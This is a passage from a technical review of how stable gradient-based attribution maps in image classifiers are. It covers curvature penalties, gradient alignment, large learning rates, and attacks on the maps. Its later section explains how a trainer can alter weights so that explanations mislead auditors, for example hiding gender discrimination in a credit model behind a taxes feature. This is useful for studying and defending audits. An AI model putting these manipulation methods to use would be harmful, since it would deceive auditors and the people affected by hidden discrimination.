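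The same experiments show a risk of penalising the Hessian of the loss at the training images. The gradients and Hessians of the loss were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, probably because the loss is nearly flat at images the network has learned almost perfectly. The standard network's normalised curvature differed by only 2.5% between the two sets.

### Aligning gradient directions

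Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, measure the angle between neighbouring gradients directly. Their cosine criterion for an input $x$ and a small change $\delta$ is

$$\Gamma_{\cos} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \cos\angle\big(\nabla g(x + \delta), \nabla g(x)\big)\Big).$$

It is 0 if the gradients point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions. For the step from $P$ to $Q$ in the two-neuron example, it is 0.5 with ReLU and about 0.06 with softplus at $\beta = 10$. Multiplying the output by 0.1 changes neither number.

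Joo and colleagues prove that, for a short step of length $\epsilon$, the criterion is at most about

$$\frac{\epsilon\,\|H(x)\|_F}{\|\nabla g(x+\delta)\|}.$$

A smaller Hessian therefore helps only if the gradient doesn't shrink along with it. In a small softplus network trained with an extra term that rewards less confident predictions, the distance between two neighbouring gradients became small only because both were short, and they still pointed in very different directions.

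The cosine criterion alone can make training unstable. It ignores length, so the gradient can shrink almost to zero at the edge of the region where training compares directions, and then reverse just beyond it. Joo and colleagues therefore penalise both the angle and the distance between the two gradients:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\lambda_{\cos}\,\Gamma_{\cos} + \lambda_2\,\|\nabla g(x+\delta) - \nabla g(x)\|\Big].$$

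At every training step, the method draws one random $\delta$ per image, with each entry between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. It treats the gradient at the original image as a constant and adjusts the weights only through the gradient at the altered image, which makes training about 25% faster.

This loss needs no second derivative with respect to the input, so it also works with ReLU. For a neuron ReLU$(w \cdot x)$, the gradient map is $w$ when $w \cdot x$ is positive, and training can change $w$. The experiments still use softplus with $\beta = 3$ to allow comparison with the Hessian penalty.

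The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes. Similarity is the average cosine between the gradient maps before and after random changes of up to 16 units per colour value. For each method, Joo and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest similarity while lowering accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

| Added to the loss | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 similarity | ImageNet-100 accuracy | ImageNet-100 similarity |
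|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.0% | 0.724 | 79.0% | 0.790 |
| Hessian penalty | 93.3% | 0.864 | 78.9% | 0.830 |
| Distance only | 93.3% | 0.908 | 78.0% | 0.913 |
| Distance and angle | 93.0% | 0.931 | 78.0% | 0.942 |

These results extend the evidence for the Hessian penalty to a larger network and larger images. They also show that the combined loss of Joo and colleagues works better than the Hessian penalty, at a slightly lower accuracy. The distance term alone accounts for about two-thirds of this advantage on CIFAR-10 and three-quarters on ImageNet-100. This term depends on the scale of the gradients, as the Hessian does, so the scale problem can't explain most of the improvement.

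A more likely explanation is that the distance term compares gradients at two separate inputs, while the Hessian describes only the area immediately around one. The test also favours the two methods that train on random changes, because it uses the same kind of change.

A stable map is useful only if it still highlights what the network relies on. Joo and colleagues check this with the insertion test, which starts from a blank image, restores the pixels in order of their scores in the map, and averages the probability of the correct class along the way. The average is higher when the map ranks the important pixels first. For gradient maps on CIFAR-10, it was 40.8% with no penalty, 46.6% with the Hessian penalty and 53.4% with the combined loss. When a targeted attack had altered the maps, the averages were 31.7%, 38.3% and 48.9%.

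With too much weight on the cosine criterion, the map highlighted the edges of the image whatever the picture showed. Such maps are extremely stable under noise, but they scored poorly on the insertion test. High similarity alone is therefore not a safe target for choosing $\lambda_{\cos}$ or any other setting.

The combined loss also requires less computation than the Hessian penalty. Training with the Hessian penalty took 9 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 14 times as long on ImageNet-100. Training with the combined loss took 4 and 5 times as long, respectively, and used about half as much memory as the Hessian penalty.

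### Lower curvature without a penalty

Two studies from 2026 try to lower curvature by other means. One, by Bhusal and colleagues, combines adversarial training with smoothing of the network's internal feature maps. In the table from Srinivas and colleagues, adversarial training lowered normalised curvature from 270.9 to 63.8, even though its loss contains no curvature term. But it took as long as CURE, about five times as long as ordinary training.

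Mehrpanah and colleagues (2026) propose simply training with a larger learning rate. Suppose the loss near a minimum has curvature $s$ in the direction of some weight. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by $1 - \alpha s$. If $s$ is greater than $2/\alpha$, the distance grows at every step and training can't settle there. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore rules out minima with a curvature above 20, and 0.2 rules out those above 10.

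A flat minimum has low curvature with respect to the weights, while attribution maps depend on curvature with respect to the input. In a single layer that multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, a change in either one affects the loss only through the product $Wx$. If the loss has a maximum curvature of $k$ with respect to $Wx$, its maximum curvature is $k\|x\|^2$ with respect to the weights and at most $k\|W\|^2$ with respect to the input. A flatter minimum therefore lowers the upper bound on input curvature, unless $\|W\|$ grows too much relative to $\|x\|$.

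Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a similar result for deep networks, on average over the randomness of training. They assume that training has almost converged, that the loss is smooth, and that a larger learning rate does not reduce the sum over layers of a ratio like $\|x\|^2/\|W\|^2$. The result concerns gradients of the log-probability, not of the pre-softmax score.

They tested the method on Imagenette with a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. An explicit curvature penalty gave the highest accuracy but took about four times as long to train. The larger learning rate gave competitive accuracy with hardly any extra computation. They observed that the stability of attribution maps depends strongly on how the network was trained, and that few papers report this. Differences between the methods above could therefore partly reflect the choice of learning rate, especially where studies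 trained each network only once.

A larger learning rate can have the opposite effect on a transformer's attention maps. It tends to increase the parameters that determine the attention, so the layer can concentrate more strongly on a few patches. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the usual attention with a version whose attention weights need not add up to 1, the larger learning rate stabilised the attention maps too. They present this as a test of their explanation, not as a finished solution.

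## Whether the defences hold against a deliberate attack

The correlations in the last three sections show how attribution maps respond to random noise. An attacker instead searches for the small change that alters the map most, so a network can do well in a noise test while its maps remain easy to attack.

### What random noise misses

For a small change $\delta$ to the input, the gradient map moves by about $H\delta$. If $\delta$ is random noise with standard deviation $\nu$ in each of the $d$ input values, the map typically moves by $\nu\|H\|_F$, and the noise itself has a typical length of $\nu\sqrt{d}$. An attacker can make a change of the same length entirely in the direction in which the gradient changes fastest. The map then moves by $\nu\sqrt{d}\,\mu$, where $\mu$ is the absolute value of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. The attack therefore moves the map further than the noise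 by a factor of

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\mu}{\|H\|_F}.$$

Networks that are equally robust to random noise can differ greatly in how well they resist a deliberate attack. Suppose two networks classify CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 input values. If one network's Hessian has 100 eigenvalues of 1, the other's has a single eigenvalue of 10, and all their other eigenvalues are zero, then both Frobenius norms are 10 and random noise moves the two gradient maps equally far. But the best attack is about 5.5 times as effective as noise of the same size on the first network and about 55 times as effective on the second. An attacker who must preserve the prediction may be unable to use the strongest direction, but Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that changes the map fastest is roughly perpendicular to the one that changes the prediction fastest.

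The Hessian penalty of Dombrowski and colleagues can't distinguish these two networks either. It estimates the Hessian's Frobenius norm by multiplying the Hessian by a random vector, which amounts to a noise test with very weak noise. The penalty still gives some protection, because $\mu$ can't exceed the Frobenius norm. When the penalty lowers the average norm from 504 to 8.5, the average $\mu$ at the same images is at most 8.5.

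### Training on the worst change

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, made the attacker part of training. For every training image $x$, their method searches for an altered image $x'$ that makes the second term of this loss as large as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(x) + c \max_{x'} \|\mathrm{IG}(x, x')\|_1.$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss, $c$ sets the strength of the penalty, and each pixel value in $x'$ must be within a fixed limit of its value in $x$. $\mathrm{IG}(x, x')$ is the integrated-gradients map of the loss, with the original image $x$ as the baseline. It divides the change in the loss from $x$ to $x'$ among the pixels, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of their scores.

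Without the absolute values, the scores would add up to $\ell(x') - \ell(x)$, by the completeness property of integrated gradients. With $c = 1$, the whole objective would then be the largest possible $\ell(x')$, which is the objective of ordinary adversarial training. But large changes of opposite sign can cancel in a sum. If one pixel raises the loss by 5 and another lowers it by 5, the sum is 0, while the sum of absolute values is 10. Adversarial training therefore only partly controls the map.

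In a single-layer model, the two objectives coincide because the worst-case change moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, so no contributions cancel. The objectives are not guaranteed to coincide in deeper networks.

Chen and colleagues call this method IG-NORM. Their second version, IG-SUM-NORM, adds the attribution term to adversarial training. Both alternate between searching for the worst $x'$ and adjusting the weights to lower the loss at that $x'$.

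They tested the networks with Ghorbani and colleagues' attack, on integrated-gradients maps of correctly classified images. The table shows how many of the 100 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 100, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets. For the flower photographs, the pixel counts are for the top 1,000.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
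|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 47% (99.2%) | 63% (98.4%) | 71% (98.7%) | 72% (98.3%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39% (90.9%) | 46% (85.7%) | 59% (85.1%) | 72% (85.4%) |
| Traffic signs | 54% (98.6%) | 69% (97.6%) | 75% (97.0%) | 74% (95.7%) |
| Flowers | 8% (86.8%) | 56% (83.8%) | 65% (85.3%) | 66% (82.4%) |

IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM both preserve more of the top pixels than adversarial training on every dataset, but on the flower dataset adversarial training alone accounts for most of the improvement. The loss of accuracy is more than five percentage points on Fashion-MNIST, although Chen and colleagues describe it as very small. They also write that their models are consistently better than adversarially trained ones. This is true of IG-SUM-NORM, but IG-NORM has a slightly lower rank correlation than adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST and the flower dataset.

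The training never came close to meeting its objective. When it stopped on MNIST, the ordinary loss was about 1, but the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. Training became unstable in deeper networks. Chen and colleagues suspect that the second derivatives the method needs cause this instability, but they think the architecture may also be unsuitable.

*Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) also alternates between attack and defence, but it penalises changes that work against a pixel's original score and otherwise gives more weight to changes at pixels whose original scores were high.

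### Penalising the strongest curvature

The search for the worst change makes training slow. In 2020, Wang and colleagues avoided it by adding the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian to the training loss. For a ReLU network, they calculate this Hessian as

$$H_{\text{loss}} = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W^\top,$$

where $p$ lists the class probabilities and $W$ has one column per class, containing the gradient of that class's score. The matrix isn't zero, because the softmax is smooth even though ReLU is not. Its non-zero eigenvalues are also those of a much smaller matrix with one row and column per class. For CIFAR-10, the method therefore needs the eigenvalues of a 10 × 10 matrix instead of a 3,072 × 3,072 one.

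With two classes, the formula shows what this penalty rewards. If the first class has probability $p_1$ and the score gradients are $w_1$ and $w_2$, the largest eigenvalue is

$$p_1(1 - p_1)\,\|w_1 - w_2\|^2.$$

Training can lower the eigenvalue by bringing the two gradients closer together, but also by making the network more confident. Raising $p_1$ from 0.5 to 0.99 divides the eigenvalue by 25, even if both gradient maps stay the same. The formula also leaves out kinks, where the gradient map of a ReLU network jumps. Testing whether the penalty helps in practice therefore requires an attack.

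Wang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-20 on 500 CIFAR-10 images, changing each colour value by up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 units. They used the top-$k$ attack from 2017 and the targeted attack from 2019. The table shows how many of the 20 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 20, for maps made with gradient times input. The paper gives the area under a curve over the four limits. Dividing this area by 3, the width of the curve's logarithmic scale, gives an average.

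| Training | Accuracy on training images | Hours per pass through the data | Overlap, top-k attack | Overlap, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | not reported | not reported | 17% | 16% |
| Largest-eigenvalue penalty | 81.2% | 0.18 | 23% | 27% |
| Adversarial training | 82.9% | 0.24 | 14% | 35% |
| IG-NORM | 49.5% | 0.44 | 52% | 85% |

The eigenvalue penalty makes the maps harder to manipulate, but about three-quarters of the top pixels still change. The rest of the ranking changes less. Under the targeted attack, Spearman's rank correlation is 0.75 with the penalty and 0.61 without it. Stronger penalties quickly reduce the classifier's accuracy, which fell from 81% to 62% on training images when the strength was tripled.

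IG-NORM has by far the most stable maps, but the network trained with it classified only half of the training images correctly. Wang and colleagues found the method slow to converge and sensitive to the initial weights, and they report the best of their attempts. The network learned so little that its maps may be stable only because they lack detail, so it is a poor test of the method.

The comparison is also unfair to adversarial training, which could change its training images by a total length of only 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 255, less than one unit in a single colour value. Wang and colleagues note that adversarial training gives much better results when pixel values run from 0 to 1, where the same length allows a much larger change.

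On ImageNet, an existing ResNet-50, adversarially trained with changes of up to 8 units per colour value, kept 74% of the top 1,000 pixels in its attribution maps under the top-$k$ attack and 73% under the targeted one. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 kept 24% under either attack. This is strong evidence that adversarial training can protect attribution maps on large images, although the training requires a lot of computation.

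Wang and colleagues also tested whether an attack on one attribution method affects others. They altered 200 ImageNet pictures to shift the centre of mass of the gradient-based map, and only 24% of the map's top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000. For the same pictures, the figure was 34% with integrated gradients and 48% with SmoothGrad. Using a second attribution method may therefore offer little protection, but they did not compare the attack with random noise. In the 2017 experiments, random changes of 8 units kept fewer than 30% of the top pixels, so noise might explain much of the effect on integrated gradients.

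### Seven versions under the same attack

In 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues compared seven versions of the same network under one attack. Their score for an image is

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \left\| \frac{h(x)}{\|h(x)\|} - \frac{h(x+\delta)}{\|h(x+\delta)\|} \right\| - \gamma\, \|l(x) - l(x+\delta)\|.$$

Here $h$ is the map and $l$ is the list of log-probabilities of all classes. The first term depends only on the angle between the two maps. It is 0 if they point in the same direction, 1.41 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. In the two-neuron example, the first term for the step from $P$ to $Q$ is 1.41 with ReLU and 0.51 with softplus at $\beta = 10$. The second term discourages changes to the prediction.

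The networks were a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, both trained from scratch on Imagenette. All the versions trained until they reached a fixed training loss. Apart from ordinary training, they were:

- **Smooth activation in training.** The ResNet used softplus with $\beta = 1$, and the transformer used GELU, a smooth function that resembles ReLU.
- **Smooth activation afterwards.** The same functions replaced ReLU in the finished network.
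- **Gradient penalty.** The loss included the squared length of the gradient of the correct class's log-probability.
- **Adversarial training.** The loss included the loss at slightly altered images.
- **Sharpness-aware minimisation.** Training lowered the loss at the worst nearby setting of the weights, which favours flat minima.
- **Large learning rate.** The ResNet used 0.5 instead of 0.005.

The table gives average scores for gradient maps over 500 images, with standard deviations after the ±. Lower scores are better. The noise column shows scores for random changes instead of the attack.

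| Training | ResNet accuracy | ResNet score, attack | ResNet score, noise | ViT accuracy | ViT score, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 ± 0.54 | 0.23 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth activation in training | 75% | 0.10 ± 0.21 | 0.15 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activation afterwards | 10% | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.13 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 ± 0.31 | 0.15 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 ± 0.29 | 0.19 | 68% | 0.08 |
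| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 ± 0.54 | 0.15 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 ± 0.24 | 0.15 | 73% | 0.07 |

A score of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. Training the ResNet with softplus makes its maps much more stable but lowers accuracy by two percentage points. The large learning rate gives the same score and raises accuracy by six points. The gradient penalty gives slightly higher accuracy still, but training takes about four times as long.

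The results for sharpness-aware minimisation depend on the kind of test. It scores 0.15 under noise, the same as the large learning rate, but its score under attack is three times as high.

Replacing ReLU after training gives the ResNet an almost perfect score, but the smoothed network's accuracy is 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. β-smoothing uses the original network for predictions and the smoothed one for explanations, so a user would see an attribution map from a network that can no longer tell the classes apart.

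Of the three training choices of Dombrowski and colleagues, the paper tests only smooth activation functions. It does not test the Hessian penalty from 2020. The penalty it calls "explicit curvature regularization" acts on the length of the gradient, not on the Hessian, and Srinivas and colleagues found that shorter gradients can lower curvature without making the pattern of a map much more stable. Weight decay was set to zero in every run. An appendix states, without giving numbers, that weight decay influences curvature but that the learning rate matters far more.

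Softplus also helped convolutional networks on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-10, training a ResNet-18 with it lowered the score from 0.35 to 0.08, while the large learning rate lowered it to 0.24. The gradient penalty raised the score to 0.57, contrary to the paper's remark that smaller datasets generally follow the same trend. On STL-10, a collection of 96 × 96 pixel photographs, softplus lowered a ResNet-34's score from 0.27 to 0.15. In small vision transformers on both datasets, a smooth activation function made almost no difference.

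### How strong the attack was

The noise results cast doubt on the attack, because noise moved the maps further than the attack did in four of the seven ResNet versions. If both used changes of the same size, a search for the change that moves the maps most should do at least as well as random noise. Either the noise was larger or the search missed changes that were easy to find, but the paper doesn't state the size of the noise, so we can't tell which.

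The attack settings suggest that the search was weak. Mehrpanah and colleagues allowed a total change of length 1, on images scaled to give pixel values a standard deviation of 1. Spread evenly over an ImageNet-sized picture, this is about 0.0026 standard deviations per colour value, or very roughly 0.15 units out of 255. For gradient-based maps, the attack took ten steps with a step size of 0.01. If each step had that length, the search could move the image at most a tenth of the allowed distance.

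The search may also have missed the kinks in the ReLU networks. Earlier attacks avoided this problem by replacing ReLU with softplus during the search. Mehrpanah and colleagues instead attacked the gradients of the log-probability, which change even within a linear region because the class probabilities change. They present this procedure as simpler and more realistic, but its derivatives contain no information about the jumps in the gradient at nearby kinks, so the search can find those jumps only by accident. The low score of the network trained with softplus is more credible in this respect, because softplus has no kinks.

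The weight $\gamma$ was only 0.0001, which may have made the scores too high. The attack's objective penalised a change of 1 in a log-probability by only 0.0001, so it did little to keep the prediction the same. Some of the larger scores could come from images whose predicted class changed.

Scores also vary widely between images, which the averages don't show. For the gradient penalty, the average score is 0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.31. One distribution that fits this has 89% of images at a score of 0 and 11% at about 1, an angle of roughly 60 degrees. In that case, an attacker who can choose which image to alter would choose one of the 11%.

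The test was again unlikely to reveal how well adversarial training can work, because the ResNet's training allowed changes of only 0.0001. Even if this limit applied to each colour value separately, the total length of the change would be at most 0.04, compared with the 1 allowed in the test.

Ordinary training may also look worse than it should because its learning rate was low. Several of the alternatives failed to train at higher rates, so Mehrpanah and colleagues used 0.005 for both ordinary training and the alternatives. The large rate was 100 times higher and also gave better accuracy. The result could therefore mean that an unusually small rate makes maps unstable, rather than that a large one gives special protection. The comparison also can't show what softplus or a gradient penalty would add at a well-chosen rate.

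### The argument for a large learning rate

As the previous section explained, a large learning rate rules out sharp minima, where the loss curves steeply as the weights change. To connect this with attribution maps, Mehrpanah and colleagues combine two inequalities from earlier work. For a squared-error loss, the total curvature with respect to the weights at a stable minimum is at most $2/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The curvature with respect to the input, multiplied by a factor $r(x)$, is at most the total curvature with respect to the weights. Together they give

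$$\text{input curvature} \le \frac{2}{\alpha\, r(x)}.$$

The factor $r(x)$ is the sum over layers from the previous section, and the argument assumes that a larger learning rate doesn't reduce it.

But a lower limit doesn't guarantee lower curvature. If $r(x)$ is 1, the limit is 400 for a learning rate of 0.005 and 4 for a rate of 0.5. A network trained at the small rate could still have a curvature of 2, and one trained at the large rate a curvature of 3. To exclude such cases, the proof assumes that the gap between the curvature and its limit shrinks as the learning rate grows, but the gap shrinks in this example too, from 398 to 1. The conclusion needs the stronger assumption that the curvature stays close to its limit at both rates.

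The proof also approximates the Hessian by products of first derivatives, which reflect how steep the class scores are but not how abruptly their gradients change direction at a ReLU kink. A small value of this approximation therefore doesn't rule out a sudden change in the map's direction.

The experiments are more convincing than the proof. In a three-layer network trained on MNIST, $r(x)$ increased with the learning rate, most clearly late in training. The gradient maps became less sensitive at higher learning rates long before training converged, although the theory covers only networks close to convergence.

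The method also has practical limits. Training diverges if the learning rate is too high, and the ResNet's scores began to rise again at excessively high rates. A single large rate made the transformers unstable, so Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the final classification layer at a tenth of the rate used for the rest of the network. The argument may also fail for adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight.

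### Attention maps under attack

These training methods often fail to protect attention maps because attention can shift further when the layer can distribute it more unevenly. With softmax attention over two patches whose scores differ by 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and an attack that swaps the scores moves the weights by a Euclidean distance of 0.65. If the scores differ by 5, the weights are 0.993 and 0.007, and the same swap moves them by 1.40.

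Mehrpanah and colleagues measure this unevenness with entropy, which is highest when all weights are equal. When a layer can reach a lower entropy, more distributions of attention are possible, and two of them can be further apart. The proof assumes that the attacker can reach any distribution above the minimum entropy, so it does not show that a small change to an image can shift attention that far.

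In the transformer trained on Imagenette, the large learning rate lowered the average entropy from 5.26 to 5.03. The maximum for 196 patches is about 5.28.

The table shows the scores under attack for five kinds of map, using either softmax attention or the unnormalised version, whose weights need not add up to 1. Attention rollout and attention flow trace attention back through the layers to the original patches.

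| Map | Softmax, small rate | Softmax, large rate | Unnormalised, small rate | Unnormalised, large rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Average over all layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Attention rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Attention flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

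With softmax attention, the large learning rate makes three of the five maps much easier to manipulate and barely affects the other two. The gradient penalty has a similar effect. Adversarial training slightly lowers four of the five scores, but it also keeps the attention almost perfectly even across patches, so a map of it is of little use.

Without normalisation, the large learning rate stabilises three of the maps, which supports the explanation that normalisation causes the problem. But it makes the map that combines attention with gradients worse. The unnormalised transformer also starts from higher scores on four of the five maps. Even with the large learning rate, only attention flow is more stable than in the softmax transformer with the small rate. (The paper's caption names ViT-B/16 for both designs, but a label in its results names the smaller ViT-Tiny for the softmax version,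 so the comparison may involve networks of different sizes.)

The benefit also depends on which function the unnormalised attention applies to its inputs. It appeared with GELU, but not with ReLU, softplus or two other functions, and the paper does not explain why.

The results on smaller datasets don't fully fit the explanation either. On CIFAR-10, the large learning rate stabilised three of the five maps even with softmax attention. On STL-10, it made four of the five unnormalised maps worse, which Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute to the small amount of training data. They trained all their networks from scratch, on Imagenette or smaller images. Most people who use a large transformer start from pretrained weights, which can't be reused once the attention mechanism has changed.

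## Manipulation by whoever trains the model

Weight decay, softplus and the Hessian penalty make it harder to mislead users by altering a network's inputs. The trainer chooses whether to use them, so they help only if the trainer wants accurate attribution maps. A bank that wants to hide discrimination can instead choose network weights that make the maps misleading for every loan application, without altering any inputs.

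### Gradients that the data do not determine

Anders and colleagues explain why a trainer has so much freedom to do this. Most possible inputs never occur in practice. For example, a 28 × 28 image with random pixel values looks like static, and photographs of clothes make up a tiny part of all possible images of that size. Researchers therefore often assume that real data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. A step along this surface turns one realistic image into another, for instance by lengthening a sleeve, while a step off it produces an unrealistic image.

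A network's predictions on the surface where real inputs lie determine how the score changes along that surface, and therefore the part of the gradient that points along it, but not the part that points off it. Two networks can therefore agree on every real input, with the same training and test errors, and still have very different gradient maps.

Consider a model with two features whose real data all lie on the line $x_2 = 0$. Let the honest score be $f(x_1)$, and let a dishonest trainer add a term:

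$$\tilde g(x_1, x_2) = f(x_1) + c\,x_2.$$

The new term is zero for all real data, so no prediction changes. But the gradient map changes from $(f'(x_1), 0)$ to $(f'(x_1), c)$, and the trainer can choose any $c$. If $f'(x_1) = 1$ and $c = 100$, the second feature gets 99% of the total score, although it has the same value in every example and so can't help distinguish them. The trainer can do the same with the corner pixels of MNIST digits, which are always black.

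Ordinary training doesn't determine $c$ either. The loss doesn't depend on it, so gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. Weight decay would shrink it towards zero, which helps when the trainer is honest, but a dishonest trainer can set $c$ after training.

In this example, gradient times input still gives the second feature a score of zero, because $x_2$ is zero. If the data lie on the line $x_2 = 1$ instead, the trainer can add $c(x_2 - 1)$ to the model, which gives the second feature a score of $c$. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives the same result.

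Anders and colleagues prove a general version for curved surfaces. Suppose the surface has $m$ dimensions and the input space has $d$. For any target map, there is a smooth function that matches the original network everywhere on the surface and whose gradient map differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most $m/d$. The proof makes the $d - m$ gradient components that point off the surface equal to the target's. After rescaling, each of the other $m$ components differs from the target by at most 1, which gives the bound. For Fashion-MNIST, they approximated the surface near each image with a 30-dimensional plane, so the bound is $30/784$, or about 0.04. Similar proofs cover gradient times input and one version of LRP.

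The map may not resemble the target even when the bound is small. Suppose real images differ only in overall brightness, so the surface is a line along which all pixels brighten equally. If the original map gives every pixel the same score, it lies entirely along this line, so the trainer can't reverse its sign without changing predictions. Yet the error between the map and its exact reverse is within the bound of $1/784$. This problem is smaller for a target unrelated to the surface, because on average only $m/d$ of its squared length lies along the surface.

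### Hiding discrimination in a credit score

Anders and colleagues illustrate the argument with a simple credit model on synthetic data. The model's weights are 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income, so gender receives 90% of the score in the gradient map. The bank then adds the applicant's taxes as a third feature. Taxes are always 40% of income, so $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero for every applicant. Adding 1,000 times this expression to the model's output changes no decision, but the weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. Gender's share of the map falls to 0.06%.

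The multiplier can be this large only because the tax rule holds exactly. If one applicant's taxes deviated from the rule by 0.001, on a scale where the highest income is 1, the score would shift by 1. That is more than half the gap of 1.8 between the scores of a man and a woman with the same income (the model codes men as 1 and women as −1). With a multiplier of 10, which would be safer for the bank, the same deviation would shift the score by only 0.01, and gender's share would still be just 6%.

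A careful auditor might notice that income and taxes have large scores of opposite sign. With gradient times input, the two scores add up to almost zero. A heatmap of absolute values would hide this clue.

### Why low curvature does not help

In the two-feature model, the added term $c\,x_2$ is linear, so its Hessian is zero and neither the Hessian penalty nor the path bound depends on $c$. The bound therefore doesn't limit how misleading the map is to begin with, only how far it moves when the input changes.

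The manipulation can even make a network look more stable in a noise test or a worst-case test. Suppose the two-neuron ReLU network from earlier has a third feature that is always zero, with a weight of 100. The gradient maps at $P$ and $Q$ are then (0.707, −0.707, 100) and (0.707, 0.707, 100), and the angle between them falls from 90 degrees to 0.8 degrees. With softplus at $\beta = 10$, the normalised curvature at these two points falls by a factor of more than 100, because the gradient is longer and the Hessian is unchanged.

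A limit on curvature restricts the trainer somewhat if the data surface is curved. The added term must be zero everywhere on the surface, so it must curve with the surface. For data on a circle of radius 1, a term that adds $c$ to the gradient at right angles to the circle must have a Hessian norm of at least $c$. But the trainer can avoid this restriction if the surface is flat in some directions, such as those of pixels that never change.

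### Networks with misleading maps

To test the theory on image classifiers, Anders and colleagues fine-tuned networks so that every map showed the number 42, whatever the image, while the outputs stayed close to the original network's. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10. The SSIM between the maps and the target was about 0.8, and the manipulation also worked on test images. A single manipulated network gave misleading maps for all three methods: gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

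Anders and colleagues write that the manipulation changed accuracy by about 0.2 percent, which is roughly right for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 92.5% to between 91.5% and 92.1%, depending on the attribution method. Someone who had never seen the original network would be unlikely to find this accuracy suspicious. The original CIFAR-10 network had been trained with weight decay of 0.0005, which did not prevent the manipulation.

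A year earlier, Heo, Joo and Moon had altered the weights of three networks already trained on ImageNet (*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, 2019). Some of these changes made the maps uninformative by highlighting the frame of every image, suppressing the pixels that originally ranked highest, or moving the map's centre of mass. Another swapped the maps for two classes, so that in a picture containing both an elephant and a fire truck, the map for "African elephant" highlighted the fire truck and the map for the fire truck highlighted the elephant.

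The table shows how often each manipulation succeeded for the attribution method it targeted. The first three rows cover 10,000 validation images, and the last two cover 200 composite pictures of elephants and fire trucks. Heo and colleagues computed the LRP maps at a late layer of the network, so they are coarser than pixel-level maps.

| Manipulation | VGG-19, LRP | VGG-19, Grad-CAM | ResNet-50, LRP | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | DenseNet-121, LRP | DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM |
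|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the frame | 88% | 89% | 83% | 97% | 27% | 82% |
| Suppress the top pixels | 96% | 96% | 62% | 100% | 54% | 98% |
| Move the centre of mass | 100% | 81% | 63% | 67% | 52% | 73% |
| Swap, map for "elephant" | 95% | 1% | 34% | 76% | 0% | 4% |
| Swap, map for "fire truck" | 95% | 70% | 32% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

Making a map uninformative was much easier than swapping two maps, which failed almost completely on DenseNet-121. The percentages also depend on thresholds that Heo and colleagues chose. For example, they counted moving the map's centre of mass by a tenth of the image's diagonal as a success.

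Accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points, usually by about two. The networks still seemed to rely on the same parts of the image, even though their explanations had changed. When Heo and colleagues removed pixels in the order given by the original map, a manipulated DenseNet-121's confidence fell about as quickly as the original network's. Removing pixels in the order given by the manipulated map had less effect than removing them at random.

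Heo and colleagues stress that manipulating one kind of map also affects others, but the size of this effect varies widely in their results. Swapping the LRP maps of VGG-19 also swapped its Grad-CAM maps in 97% of cases. But when they made the Grad-CAM maps of ResNet-50 highlight the frame, fewer than 1% of its LRP maps did the same. Comparing several attribution methods can therefore expose some manipulations, unless the trainer has targeted every method being compared.

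Adversarial training did not make a ResNet-50 any safer. Heo and colleagues continued the adversarial training while they manipulated the maps, and the network's predictions remained as resistant to altered images as before. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. Making VGG-19 produce convincingly false SmoothGrad maps lowered its top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring ones) by about 10 percentage points. However, that experiment targeted the plain gradient map, so a manipulation aimed directly at SmoothGrad might reduce accuracy less.

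*DiffGradCAM* (2025) describes a stress test for new attribution methods in which networks are trained so that class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM, point to the edges of the image.

### Explanations that probe artificial inputs

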